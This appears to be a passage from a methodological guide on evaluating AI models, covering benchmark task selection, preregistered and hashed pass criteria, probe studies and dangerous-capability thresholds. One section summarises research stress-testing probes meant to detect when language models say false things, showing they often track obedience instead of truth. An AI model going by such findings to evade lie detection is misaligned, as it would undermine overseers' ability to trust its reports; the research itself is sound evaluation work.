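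The screen mattered more for smaller groups of tasks. Only three of the 20-step tasks mainly tested authentication (proving to another program that the agent has permission to use it), and the screen flagged two of them. The pass rate was about 6% across all three and 17.9% on the one left. Someone who saw only the 6% figure might conclude that agents can hardly authenticate in long tasks.

"No passes" is also an arbitrary cut-off. At least two other tasks had a single pass in 95 attempts, and one of them had the same mismatch between instructions and grader. Loosening the cut-off to cover such tasks would take credit away from the models that passed them, which could change the ranking.

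Mistakes in code can also undermine a frozen screen. Singh's code left out one of the frozen rules for admitting comparisons and misread some of the files. Fixing both mistakes increased the number of usable comparisons from 1,155 to 1,707. Among the older models, the share of comparisons with a detectable difference rose from 17.5% to 26.5%. The code had left out many of the larger comparisons, in which differences are easier to detect, but its existing calculations were all correct.

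### Selecting tasks by the models' own results

Before releasing *Claw-Eval-Live*, a benchmark that tests agents on office work and computer repairs, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used results from a set of pilot models to select 105 of 157 working tasks. They dropped tasks that all the pilot models passed or all failed, under a pass rule for the selection phase. From the rest, they chose the tasks that best preserved a designated ranking of the top pilot models, while including at least one task of every type.

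Removing tasks that are too easy or too hard for the pilot models makes a benchmark better at separating those models, but it can disadvantage later ones. If every pilot model fails a task, the benchmark leaves it out, and a new model that could do it gets no credit. The scores also become harder to interpret. The best model passed 66.7% of the released tasks, but an employer can't infer from this what share of office work it could do, because the tasks were selected by difficulty.

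Selecting tasks to preserve a ranking can also make one of two equally good models look better. Suppose Models A and B each pass half of 157 tasks, independently of each other. There will be about 39 tasks that only Model B passes. If the designated ranking puts Model A first, the selection excludes those 39 and takes 105 of the remaining 118. Model A will then score about 67% on the selected tasks and Model B about 33%.

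If the models' passes were mostly luck, rerunning both models on the selected tasks would bring their scores back to about 50%. But if each model is reliably good at different tasks, Model A will stay ahead however many times they are rerun, because the benchmark no longer contains the tasks that only Model B can do. The real selection used finer scores, more models and a requirement to cover every type of task, so its effect may be much smaller. Li, Tang and colleagues published the selection formula, so readers can at least see what it favours.

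Researchers can reduce this bias by screening tasks with models that they won't later rank, or by using criteria that don't depend on scores, such as whether the instructions are complete. They can also report results on all the candidate tasks alongside results on the selected ones. If the ranking is the same on both, the screen didn't change it. Readers won't know which ranking is right if the two differ, so researchers should say beforehand which one is the main result. Anyone who inspects suspicious tasks for faults shouldn't know which models failed them, or they may look harder for faults in the tasks that their favourite model failed.

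## How can a reader check that a criterion was fixed in advance?

Readers often have only the researchers' word that they chose a threshold before seeing the results. Some researchers publish a record that others can check. They write the rule in a file, compute the file's hash (a short code that changes if the file does), have someone else date the hash, run the study, and then publish the file with a list of every change.

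### Writing the rule down

The file should contain everything that could change the verdict. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) tested whether three leading models could work out the laws of three unfamiliar worlds from everyday descriptions. In one of them, for example, force produces speed instead of acceleration. For each world, Zhang froze a file with the predictions, the pass criteria, the exact prompts and the judging scripts.

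A rule written as code leaves less to interpretation than one written in words. Zhang banned a list of physics terms from the models' answers and asked two other language models to check for them. In the shrinking world, the two judges disagreed 18 times, and a human audit found that the OpenAI judge's verdict was faulty in 16 of those cases. The judge had either reported words that weren't in the answer or objected to words that weren't on the list. A short script that searched for the listed words would have made neither mistake.

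Researchers can also fix the wording of their conclusions in advance. *Knowing the Store* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, had text ready for some of its possible outcomes before scoring. When one prediction failed, the researchers struck out half of the prepared text as defective and recorded the change.

### Taking the file's fingerprint

The usual hashing method, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a 64-character code, called a hash, which anyone with the file can recompute. If a researcher changes a pass mark in the file from 75% to 80%, or even adds a space, the hash is completely different. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Researchers can therefore publish the hash of their plan at the start, keep the plan private, and release it later so readers can check that the hashes match.

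A hash of the frozen design lets readers check that a criterion was fixed in advance only if the researchers also keep the exact file. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, saved the hash but not a byte-for-byte copy of the file, so readers have nothing to compare the hash with.

A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the researchers published the hash. It does not show when they wrote the file.

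### Getting an outside date

Many researchers rely on Git, a program that stores successive versions of files. Git dates each saved version, called a commit, by the clock on the user's own computer. The user can set that clock back or rebuild the history with different dates, and if the repository was private, no outsider has an older copy to compare.

*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) dates one freeze to 09:16:03 UTC on 26 October 2026, but says that only a private repository records this time and that no outsider confirmed it. Readers can use the printed hash to check that a copy of the plan is the right one, but they have to trust the researchers about the date.

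A reader can check the criterion against a plan filed in a public registry. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) registered its protocol on OSF, a site that stores and dates research plans. Before the first question of each round, the study's code also saved the registration's address in that round's records, which links the results to a particular plan.

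A date recorded by an outside party proves that the file existed by then. It doesn't prove that nobody had seen the data, because a researcher can register a plan after finishing the study. It also doesn't prove that there was only one plan. A researcher could register ten plans, each for a different independent test, and publish only the one that works. If there is no real effect, she has a 40% chance of a false positive, the same as if she had run the ten tests without registering any plans.

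Readers can spot this more easily if the registry publicly lists all of a researcher's plans. They can't if the plans are under embargo, as the two OSF registrations were until the paper appeared, or if the researcher timestamped only hashes of the plans.

Other records can help show that nobody had seen the data. *Before the Choice* (2026), a probe study of Google's Gemma 4 model, ran its test set once and kept logs of who had opened it. Its main prediction failed, and it left the other two untested. The logs are useful evidence, but the researchers kept them themselves, and a log doesn't show whether someone read another copy of the data. A test whose questions someone else holds is more convincing, as is a plan that a third party dated before the model's release, at least when the researchers had no early access.

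### An outside date after the answers but before the grades

Moon tested whether open models follow an instruction to answer only when their chance of being right exceeds a stated threshold. Telling the models that they could reply "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that option available, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect.

The five original hypotheses in Moon were frozen and hashed before the main run, and a log lists every later change with its reason. Moon calls this record "self-attested". The log is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on the entries before it, so altering an early entry changes every later hash. But an author can rebuild the whole chain, so it proves little until an outsider has a copy of one of its hashes.

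Moon had an outsider date the record once, after the models had finished answering but before any grading. This reasonably protects hypotheses that depend on grades, such as the prediction that all 12 model versions would score worse than a model that never answered. Two other hypotheses didn't depend on grades. One used the probabilities that models gave to two options, and the other used multiple-choice questions. As Moon points out, the numbers for both already existed when the outsider dated the record, so readers have only Moon's own chain for those two hypotheses.

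### New versions instead of edits

Zhang wrote each file's hash into the file's own header. Adding the hash changes the file, so readers also need to know which part to hash. Zhang then put a Git tag, a permanent-looking label, on the commit. An automatic check rejects any commit in which the hash no longer matches the file.

The check Zhang describes catches careless edits, but the owner of a repository can change the file and the hash together and then move the tag. Neither the hash nor the tag has an independent timestamp, and only someone with an older copy of the repository's history could see the tampering. Zhang therefore overstates the check by presenting it as making quiet changes to the criteria impossible.

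The rule about corrections is more useful. If Zhang finds a flaw in a criterion after running the experiment, the old file stays as it is and a new version gets its own hash and tag. Two of the three worlds have a second version, with a prompt that also asks for the smallest possible set of rules and for links between them. This prompt raised the overall pass rates and produced the headline result of 6 passes in 15 trials for each of these worlds. Both versions remain in the record, so readers can compare the prompts. However, in the list of locked versions, the tags for Aristotle's world go from 0.1 to 0.3. Version 0.2 may have been a draft that Zhang never ran, but a version record should account for every number.

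The frozen files also preserve predictions that turned out wrong. Zhang expected the models' most common mistake in the shrinking world to be inventing a hidden quantity, such as energy, that was running down. That mistake caused only one of the eight failures at the first stage.

### A headline from an added test

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, studied whether chat models reply in the user's own variety of English. They froze their plan on 1 October 2026 and released it with a log of deviations. The paper lists eight deviations and reports on every registered prediction, including several that failed and one they never tested.

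Kou and colleagues' main finding is that preference training, in which a model learns to favor one of two replies, favored matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English or Singlish in all ten series of open models. But this result comes from a test they added after the freeze, so it is exploratory by the usual definitions. The planned test gave a result in the same direction in nine of the ten series, and its confidence interval excluded zero in only two. The body of the paper reports all of this, but the abstract gives only the stronger result.

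The paper says that the freeze happened at 2:51 a.m. Hong Kong time, before any main results existed, and that its numbers come from result files copied on the same date. If both dates are right, the main runs took less than a day, but one of the dates may be a mistake. Readers can ask the researchers about this because the paper gives both dates.

### A ledger with gaps in it

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies which concepts one language model can convey to another in words. Its appendix has a table of 32 protocols and checks with the date and outcome of each, including null results, a protocol the team queued but did not run, and an experiment marked "run; not reported in this draft". Most papers would leave out the last two.

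The record is weaker as proof of timing. Only seven of the 32 rows include part of a hash, either 8 or 16 of its 64 characters. The others refer to a note, a server record or an entry in a longer ledger. Eight characters allow only about 4.3 billion combinations, so an ordinary computer could find a different file that matches. Nothing suggests that anyone did this, but printing the full hash would rule it out.

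Spangher and colleagues number the entries in the longer ledger, and the ones they cite run from 120 to 235. The numbering lets a reader see that the table refers to 19 of the 116 entries in that range. The rest may be routine maintenance, but a reader would have to go through the full ledger to find out whether the researchers dropped other experiments.

### What an honest deviation looks like

Researchers who change a rule should report the old rule, the new rule, the reason for the change, the results they had seen by then, and the outcome under both rules. The outcome under the old rule matters most, because it lets readers see whether the change made a difference. Readers can make this comparison for four changes by Moon and Kou and colleagues.

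| Study and change | Results known at the time | Outcome under the old rule | Outcome under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kou: resample all requests together, not within each type of task | Not stated | Effect clear in all ten series | Effect clear in all ten series |
| Kou: compare replies to the same request, instead of fitting the planned statistical model | At least some | Effect clear in two of ten series | Effect clear in all ten series |
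| Kou: add up to 60,000 training pairs, not 20,000 | Some results at 20,000 | No effect | Effect in all four training runs |
| Moon: require the whole confidence interval, not just the estimate, to reach 0.05 | Answers not yet graded | "Clear yes" | "In between" |

The first change made no difference, so readers can ignore it. The second and third produced findings that the original plan would not have. Those findings may well be true, but they need a new test.

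The third change also shows how hard it is to reconstruct events afterwards. Kou and colleagues meant to try the larger dose only if the 20,000 pairs had some effect on the features the model was trained on. The pairs did have an effect, but the researchers say they can't verify whether they checked this before launching the larger run.

Moon's change made it harder to support the claim that models decline more questions they would have answered correctly than they would if they followed their own estimates of being correct. The estimate was 0.068, above the threshold, but the interval ran from 0.012 to 0.122. Researchers have less reason to hide a change like this, but they should still log it.

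A convenient way to publish the whole record is to reprint it in the paper, as Singh's audit of compressed models does with all four frozen protocols and their dated amendments. Software checked the reprinted wording against the original files. But Singh didn't log the prompts used to extract claims from the sources with language models, so no one can release them now.

### Plans registered after the search is over

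A researcher can follow every step above and still mislead readers by searching for the best configuration before registering it. The earlier evaluator's model should fail a pass mark of 73%, but it passes about 75% of the time if she reports the best of ten configurations. Suppose she now registers that configuration and pass mark, has an outside party date the registration, and runs the study on the same 300 items. If she has turned off the randomness in the model's answers, it will give almost the same answers as before, so the registered study will also pass about 75% of the time. On 300 new items it would pass only 13% of the time.

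Few other fields have this problem in such a pure form, because people don't give identical answers when a psychologist repeats an experiment.

Researchers should disclose which models and items they used in pilot runs, how many configurations they tried, what they found, and whether any pilot items reappear in the main study. Moon reports two pilots. One suggested which way two of the hypotheses would go, and Moon excluded that pilot's items from the main study. The other used 80 separate items and showed that mentioning "I abstain" raised abstention, so Moon made the version without that line the main test.

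Even if the main study uses fresh items, readers need to know about the other configurations, because passing under one is weaker evidence if the model failed under nine others.

*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* went further and registered its pilot. The first part of the plan, filed before the pilot, fixed the data, the candidate settings and the criteria for choosing among them. The researchers filed the second part after the pilot but before seeing any answers from the main study, and code read the final settings from the pilot's results. Readers can therefore see which settings were considered and how the final ones were chosen.

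*Knowing the Store* includes additions that the researchers registered before running them but after they knew the project's earlier results on the same items. The researchers describe this timing and don't claim that the additions are confirmatory.

No record can prove that researchers ran no undisclosed pilots. If they fully describe several failed attempts, a reader has some reason to think they are reporting the rest, but that is a judgment about their honesty.

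### A checklist for readers

Readers who have time for only one of these checks should compare the main claim in the abstract with the test the researchers planned.

1. Is the frozen file available, and does its hash match the one in the paper?
2. Did anyone other than the researchers record the date?
3. What data existed on that date, including ungraded answers and earlier runs on the same items?
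4. Does the main claim rest on a planned test or on one added later?
5. Does the paper account for every version of the plan and every registered prediction?
6. For each change, does the paper give the result under the old rule?
7. What pilots did the researchers run, and did they reuse the same items?

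## How do selection and frozen thresholds affect probe studies?

Everything so far about pass marks and dated plans applies to probe studies too, but probe scores are harder to interpret. Researchers can check a model's answer to a maths problem, but they have no independent list of what its activations contain to check a probe's results against. A low score could mean that the information is missing or that the probe is bad at finding it.

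### Training a probe

To train a probe, researchers collect examples with known labels, such as true and false statements. They run the model on each example and save its activations at one layer and one token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, h. In *Before the Choice*, the study of Gemma 4, the researcher saved 62 lists of 5,376 numbers per example, from different depths in the network.

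The researchers then fit a classifier, usually a logistic regression. It estimates the probability that a statement is true as:

1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the probabilities fit the labels, while the model stays the same. The researchers then score the probe on examples left out of training.

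A probe with thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred training examples can memorise its training data. Researchers therefore penalise large weights, which is called regularisation, and must choose the strength of the penalty. They also choose the layer, the token, the metric, the score that counts as success and the baseline. *Before the Choice* tried 17 depths, two probe sizes and four regularisation strengths, for a total of 136 versions of one probe, and had 77 pairs of examples for choosing between them.

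Researchers also choose the training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compares eight earlier probes meant to detect when a model says something false. Some use the activations at the last token of an answer, and others use those at most of the answer's tokens. One uses the activations at the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?"

They tested these probes on models playing people with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first test, the true answers came from the model as an ordinary assistant and the false ones from the model in character. A probe could do well on this test by detecting which instructions the model had received, so in the second test both answers followed the same in-character instructions. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer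 obeyed it. The table gives AUROC scores for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What the probe trained on | Different instructions | Same instructions | Correct answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 honest and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
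| The same kind of statements, plus correct answers that disobey instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first three probes look equally good in the first column. In the last column, all three usually rate the wrong answer as more truthful, so they seem to detect obedience at least as much as truth.

Von Klinski and colleagues built the probe in the bottom row. They say its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because they designed its training data to remove this problem. Its 0.976 is more impressive, although the true answers in that test also go against the model's instructions. They suspect that other confusions remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests for specific confusions but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same instructions.

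### Choosing a layer by its test score

Researchers often train a probe at every layer and report the best score. That score is too high on average unless they choose the layer using validation data, which are examples kept separate from those used to compute the reported score.

In their study of brain recordings, Jeon and colleagues found that choosing the layer on validation data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average across 36 cells, and by 0.191 in the worst cell. The cells include each network with both pretrained and random weights.

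They also asked whether a middle layer gives a better score than the network's output. If the layer is chosen on test data, it can never score below the output, because the output is one of the layers compared. In 9 of the 36 cells, a middle layer seemed to beat the output when they chose on test data but lost by more than 0.01 when they chose on validation data. For a network called LuMamba on the Alzheimer's dataset, a lead of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139.

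The middle layer still led in 11 cells. The largest lead, 0.202, was for the researchers' own network on recordings of people imagining movements. But the same network with random weights had a lead of 0.183, so pretraining can't be the main reason for the lead. Five of the 11 leads were in networks with random weights.

Most of the 0.034 average drop comes from the Alzheimer's dataset, which has only 159 test recordings from four people. That dataset had the six largest drops. Its average drop was 0.075, compared with about 0.013 across the other two datasets.

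This makes the result easier to reconcile with the much smaller bias found in *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes to recover facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter, from the activations of 16 models. Choosing the best of 12 layers after seeing all the scores raised accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Each task had about 800 examples covering hundreds of different words, so a few odd examples couldn't change the result much.

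The true bias in the spelling study could be slightly larger. Acharya and colleagues chose the layer for each portion of the data by how accurate its probes were on the other portions, but they had trained some of those probes on the portion being tested. They acknowledge that this kept the selection from being fully separate from the test.

The bias in the EEG study could be smaller than 0.034, because the drop reflects both luck in the highest test score and cases where the validation data pointed to a worse layer. For the LaBraM network on the Alzheimer's dataset, the layer that did best on validation data scored 0.113 below the output on the test. That score is an unbiased estimate for the layer, but the researchers would have done better to use the output. When the data come from a handful of people, naming one layer in advance may work better than choosing one on validation data. Jeon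 and colleagues recommend publishing the scores for every layer so readers can see how much depends on the choice. They added the validation rule after seeing their first results, and they describe the study as exploratory.

von Klinski and colleagues made an exception to their own layer rule. They used the earliest layer with the highest validation score, but for two of the older probes this gave layers 4 and 5, which are very early in the network. For those two they chose the layers that did best on a separate role-play dataset, 22 and 36. They disclosed the change, reported the results for the early layers too, and noted that the probes' developers had chosen layers in the same way. Since the exception was meant to help probes that compete with their own, readers have little reason to suspect it.

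### The first layer above 0.6

Researchers also use probes to find where in a network, or when during training, some information first appears, which requires a cut-off. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, uses a cut-off of 0.60 to identify the first layer and 0.70 to identify the first training step. The study follows a small open model, OLMo 2, through 37 saved copies from its first 36,000 training steps.

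One set of sentences tests whether the model registers moral meaning that depends on context. For example, replacing "protect" with "humiliate" in "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother" changes the moral meaning of the lie. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth. The probe's accuracy rose from about 0.55 before the model was trained to 0.83 at the end of the model's training, so the point at which the information "appeared" depends on the accuracy threshold.

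| Cut-off | When accuracy reaches it |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | by step 2,000 |
| 0.70 | by step 3,000 |
| 0.78 | by step 5,000 |
| 0.85 | not within 36,000 steps |

The onset step also depends on how the researcher scores the probe. When the training and test sentences were of the same types and accuracy was averaged over all 16 layers, the moral-context probe reached 0.70 at step 5,000 instead of 3,000. The step 5,000 figure is based on an average of four random splits of the sentences, which individually reached 0.70 at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. A grammar probe, which had only one split, reached 0.70 at step 6,000, so whether moral context comes before grammar depends on the split. With a cut-off of 0.80, neither probe would have had an onset, because both level off at about 0.77.

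A low cut-off, such as 0.60, can be barely above what a probe scores before the model has learned anything. A probe for morally loaded words averaged 0.586 across the layers of an untrained model, because even a random network passes on some information about which words it received.

A "first layer" rule also makes a false onset more likely, because any layer can reach the threshold by chance. Suppose no layer contains the information and the test has 80 sentences, half of each kind. Each layer then has about a 5% chance of scoring at least 0.60. If 16 layers were independent, at least one would reach 0.60 just over half the time, and the researcher would report an onset. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

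Reblitz-Richardson puts little weight on the order of the onsets, because it matches how easily a simple word-based classifier can separate each set of sentences. The accuracy curves are more informative than the onset dates, and readers can apply any cut-off to them.

### A frozen rule for the wrong quantity

The same study shows that a result can meet a preregistered rule and still mislead. Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise it took, when added to the activations, to push a probe's accuracy below 0.60. For the moral-context sentences, this amount seemed to fall during later training, as if the model's representation were becoming more fragile.

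Under the preregistered rule, the fall in the noise level counted as real if it was at least 1.0 between steps 7,000 and 30,000 and larger than the variation between splits at both steps. The noise level fell by 2.19, from 4.65 to 2.46, and the variation was at most 0.84, so it met both conditions.

A fixed amount of noise disrupts small activations more than large ones. When Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to the size of each layer's activations, the decline largely flattened out. Meeting the rule had shown that the decline appeared in other splits of the sentences, but not that it had anything to do with how the model represents morality.

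### What should a probe have to beat?

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion drawn from a probe's score. Jeon and colleagues tried to identify which of eight emotions a person was feeling from brain recordings. Guessing would score about 0.125, and probes on six pretrained networks scored between 0.147 and 0.168, so all six networks look at least slightly useful compared with guessing. But a much simpler method, which measures the strength of brain waves in five frequency bands, beat every network. It averaged 0.177 to 0.190, depending on how the recordings were prepared.

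To check whether this simple method was detecting a real connection between recordings and emotions, they retrained it 500 times on each of three splits after shuffling the labels. Shuffling removes that connection, so the resulting scores show what chance can produce. The shuffled scores averaged about 0.118, and none matched the real score on its split.

Networks with random weights are another useful baseline. On a sleep dataset, five of the six pretrained networks beat the brain-wave method, but three of those five did better with random weights than with pretrained ones.

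The baseline mattered just as much for Acharya and colleagues. They wanted to know how much of the information about a word's last letter remains at the end of the prompt if the prompt doesn't ask about it. They calculated the share that remains as:

(score without the question − baseline) / (score with the question − baseline)

When the baseline always guessed the most common letter, the share was 0.503, so half the information seemed to be there without the question. The share fell to −0.009 with a stronger baseline, which guesses from the word's length and which letters it contains but not their order. A researcher could have reported from the same activations that half the information remained or that none did, depending on the baseline.

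A strong baseline can also expose a badly designed task. When the task was to count how often a letter occurs in a word, only 2 of the 16 models had probes that beat the best guess from the word alone. The researchers found that their sampling was at fault, because high counts came mostly from long words. Length alone predicted 44% of the answers, compared with 31% for always guessing the most common answer.

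About half of the questions with an answer of three asked about the letter "e", so they had to balance the letters and the number of repeats as well as the lengths. With the new questions, probes for 14 of the 16 models beat the baseline. If they had stopped at the first result, they might have concluded that most of the models had no information about letter counts.

A criterion fixed in advance stopped Acharya and colleagues from making one attractive claim. In small models, a probe recovered a word's last letter much more often than the model stated it correctly. The gap shrank from 0.424 in the smallest models to 0.013 in the largest, and its correlation with model size was −0.81. But the probe's accuracy in the largest models was 0.99 or 1.00, so the gap had to shrink as the models' own answers improved.

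Their preregistered rule required the trend to hold on a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The correlation had to be at least 0.4 in absolute value, with a p-value below 0.05. It was −0.31, with a p-value of 0.24, so they didn't claim that the gap narrows with size.

### A test that missed a known answer

Researchers can check a test on a positive control, where they already know the answer is yes, and on a null simulation, which is artificial data with no real effect. Merin (2026) used both in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* to develop a test for whether a model works out intermediate steps that it never writes down.

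Suppose a model has to calculate a + b − c. If a probe can recover a + b from the activations, the model may have added the two numbers, or it may have blended them in some general way that lets a probe recover many combinations, including a − b. Merin therefore wrote pairs of problems that differ only in whether the first step adds or subtracts. If the model computes the step it needs, its activations should favor the sum in the addition problems and the difference in the subtraction problems.

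The first version of the test compared how accurately probes could recover the two values. Merin tried it on Qwen2.5-7B at the token just before the model wrote an intermediate value. The model wrote this value correctly 91% of the time, so the activations at that point almost certainly contained it. But the test score was 0.017, below the threshold for detecting it. The test failed because probes at that point could recover even random functions of the two numbers with 99% to 100% accuracy, so accuracy couldn't distinguish the value the model needed.

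For the second version, Merin measured how much of the variation in the activations each value explains, after removing what copies of the numbers could account for. Let D₊ be the sum's share minus the difference's share in the addition problems, and D₋ the difference's share minus the sum's share in the subtraction problems. The score is:

½(D₊ + D₋) / N

N is the average share that the needed value explains. If the activations always favor sums by the same amount, D₊ and D₋ cancel out and the score is zero.

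To set the threshold for a positive result, Merin simulated 420 sets of activations that contained copies and blends of the numbers but no computed value. The highest score was 0.19, which Merin multiplied by 1.5 and rounded up to 0.30. A positive result also required D₊, D₋ and the confidence interval for their average to be above zero. A result was negative if the top of that interval was below 0.10 × N. Any other result was unclear.

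With these rules frozen, Merin ran the test on two new positive controls, which scored 0.65 and 0.48. None of 420 new simulations passed, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.7%, at least for the kinds of blending the simulations included.

One of the two controls, Mistral-7B, was a substitute. Merin had required control models to solve at least 80% of the problems, and Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 78%, so Merin declared it unscorable. Merin ruled out a 3-billion-parameter version after a pilot and chose Mistral, already knowing the first model's result. But the test was already frozen, and the 80% threshold concerns whether a model can do the task, not whether the test works. Counting the 1.5B model as a failed control would have made little sense, because the activations of a model that gets many problems wrong may not contain the right value.

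The replacement limits what the controls show, since both controls were models that do the task well. Merin then applied the test to Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers several times before answering. Ouro-1.4B solved 67% of the problems in one version and 77% in the other, enough to pass that experiment's own screen.

In Ouro's addition problems, the sum explained 0.6% of the remaining variation and the difference 0.4%. In the subtraction problems, the sum explained 0.1% and the difference 0.8%. These shares give D₊ = 0.2, D₋ = 0.7 and N = 0.7, for a score of about 0.64 (0.63 with unrounded shares), roughly twice the bar. Because the shares are much smaller than the 11% to 15% in the positive controls, Merin ran 270 more simulations with signals as weak as Ouro's, and none of them passed.

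The first version of the test also gave a positive result for Ouro, with a score of 0.157. Later simulations showed that blending alone could produce a score of 0.14, so the original result was much weaker evidence than it had seemed, although the conclusion still held.

In small models that Merin trained from scratch, the new test gave a positive result wherever the value was present, including at positions where the model didn't use it. A positive result is therefore evidence that the activations contain the value, but not that the model relies on it. The test also gave one false positive in another 270 simulations.

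### A sealed test with an insensitive probe

*Before the Choice* tested whether a model's activations contain information about a path it is about to reject. Gemma 4 read a description of two branching paths with rewards at the end and had to choose A or B. Using the model's activations from just before it answered, a probe had to pick the second stop on the rejected path from six candidates. The problems came in pairs, and the probe had to get both right, which would happen 1 time in 36 (about 0.028) with independent guessing.

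The researcher froze the probe and required it to beat four baselines, with the whole 95% confidence interval for each difference above zero. On the sealed test of 293 pairs, the probe scored 0.020, while a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, scored 0.195. The probe had also scored lower than this baseline on the development data (0.030 against 0.156), but the researcher ran the test as planned and reported that the probe had failed.

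The probe's failure to identify stops on the rejected path doesn't show that Gemma 4 ignores that path. The researcher went back to the development data and found that the probe couldn't reliably identify stops on the chosen path either, even though the prompt printed their names. The probe represented each stop by the numbers the model assigns to that stop's name in any text, which don't depend on the particular problem. Other probes read the model's choice from the same activations with an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00.

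When the researcher represented each stop by its activations in the problem itself, the score on pairs rose to 0.688. That wasn't good evidence of a rejected path either, because only two stops were second on a path, and a method could identify the one on the chosen path and pick the other. A method that did this scored 0.818, so even a much better probe could not have answered the question with this task.

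The researcher then designed pairs of new problems in which the rejected path split into two branches, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The branches swapped roles between the two problems in each pair. The probe had to identify the branch that led to the reward. The researcher planned to count a pair as correct only if both answers were right, and to compare the share of correct pairs with 0.25, the share expected from random guessing.

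But the two guesses may not be independent. For a probe that is right half the time, the chance of getting both right is:

0.5 × 0.5 + the covariance between the two answers being right

The covariance can range from −0.25 to 0.25. Suppose a probe always gives opposite answers to the two problems but picks at random which problem gets which answer. It gets both right or both wrong, so it scores 0.50, which is chance level. In a null simulation with such a probe, the planned test gave a false positive every time.

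The researcher replaced the rule before collecting any activations for the new problems. The new rule counts each answer separately and compares accuracy with 0.50, using a test that allows for related problems. In 5,000 simulated datasets of each kind, it gave false positives 2.5% of the time for independent guesses and 2.2% for opposite guesses, compared with an intended rate of 2.5%. If the researcher had registered 0.25 and refused to change it, the study would have had a dated record of its threshold, but a useless probe could have passed it.

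The new experiment also had a positive control, in which the probe had to identify the first stop on the chosen path from 12 candidates with an accuracy of at least 0.80. Its accuracy was only 0.399. The researcher had chosen the layer by its score on the main task, where every layer performed close to chance, so the choice was mostly luck. The main result was 0.479, which the researcher called inconclusive instead of negative.

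After adding 3,000 problems, the researcher chose the layer by its score on the positive control. This also avoids the bias from choosing layers on test data, because the choice doesn't depend on the main result. On held-out problems, the control now scored 0.886. Accuracy on the main task was 0.521 (95% interval 0.480 to 0.557), which was not significantly different from guessing (p = 0.18).

This negative result is much more informative than the first. It is evidence against any signal that would let this probe get much more than 56% right, but it doesn't rule out a fainter signal, since a probe can pass a control with a strong signal and still miss a weak one. The researcher estimated that another test would have only about a 35% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02, and ended the study.

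### A digit that was there all along

Merin found that a standard probe can miss even a digit the model has just read. In one experiment, the probe's task was to recover the last digit of the largest number in a maths question from the activations at the end of the prompt. It scored 40.8%, the same as always guessing the most common digit.

To find out whether the digit was really missing, Merin made ten copies of each question that differed only in one digit. The activations for the ten copies share the effect of the rest of the question, so subtracting their average from each leaves mostly the effect of the digit. A probe trained on these differences averaged 0.79 to 0.88 in three models and at least 0.92 in Ouro-1.4B. Standard probes on the same questions scored 0.12 to 0.27, where guessing gives 0.10.

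The digit has only a small effect on the activations, and a standard probe has to distinguish that effect from all the other differences between questions. More training data helps, but the best standard probe still reached only 0.52 with about 45,000 training questions. The method with ten copies can show that a digit is present, but it can't replace a standard probe because it needs all ten versions of a question.

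A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country containing a given city. From the middle layers onwards, a probe could identify the country from the activations at the last token of the prompt with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00. But when Merin replaced those activations with ones from a prompt about a city in another country, the answer didn't change, at least through layer 20. When Merin replaced the activations at the city's name instead, the answer changed to the other country's capital 85% of the time.

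## Should pass marks for dangerous-capability tests be fixed before testing?

Companies developing advanced AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The company usually runs the tests on its own model, decides what score is worrying, and publishes the results in a model report (also called a system card). A worrying score can mean adding safeguards or delaying the release, so the company has a financial reason to prefer a low score.

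Reporting the best of several results makes a model look better on an ordinary benchmark but more dangerous on a dangerous-capability test. Anthropic reports the highest score across several versions of a model, including some without safeguards, to estimate the most the model could do. A company that wanted a reassuring result would instead put little effort into testing the model, or move the threshold after seeing the score.

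### Ruling a capability out or in

A rule-out threshold is a score below which evaluators conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability. It works best on an easy test, because a model that fails at something easy will probably fail at the real task too. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for model reports (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), gives an invented example in which science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly can't give expert help in a real laboratory, but one that scores higher needs further testing because it may only be good at multiple choice.

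A rule-in threshold is a score above which evaluators conclude that a model probably has the capability. It requires a test hard enough that a model is unlikely to do well without that capability.

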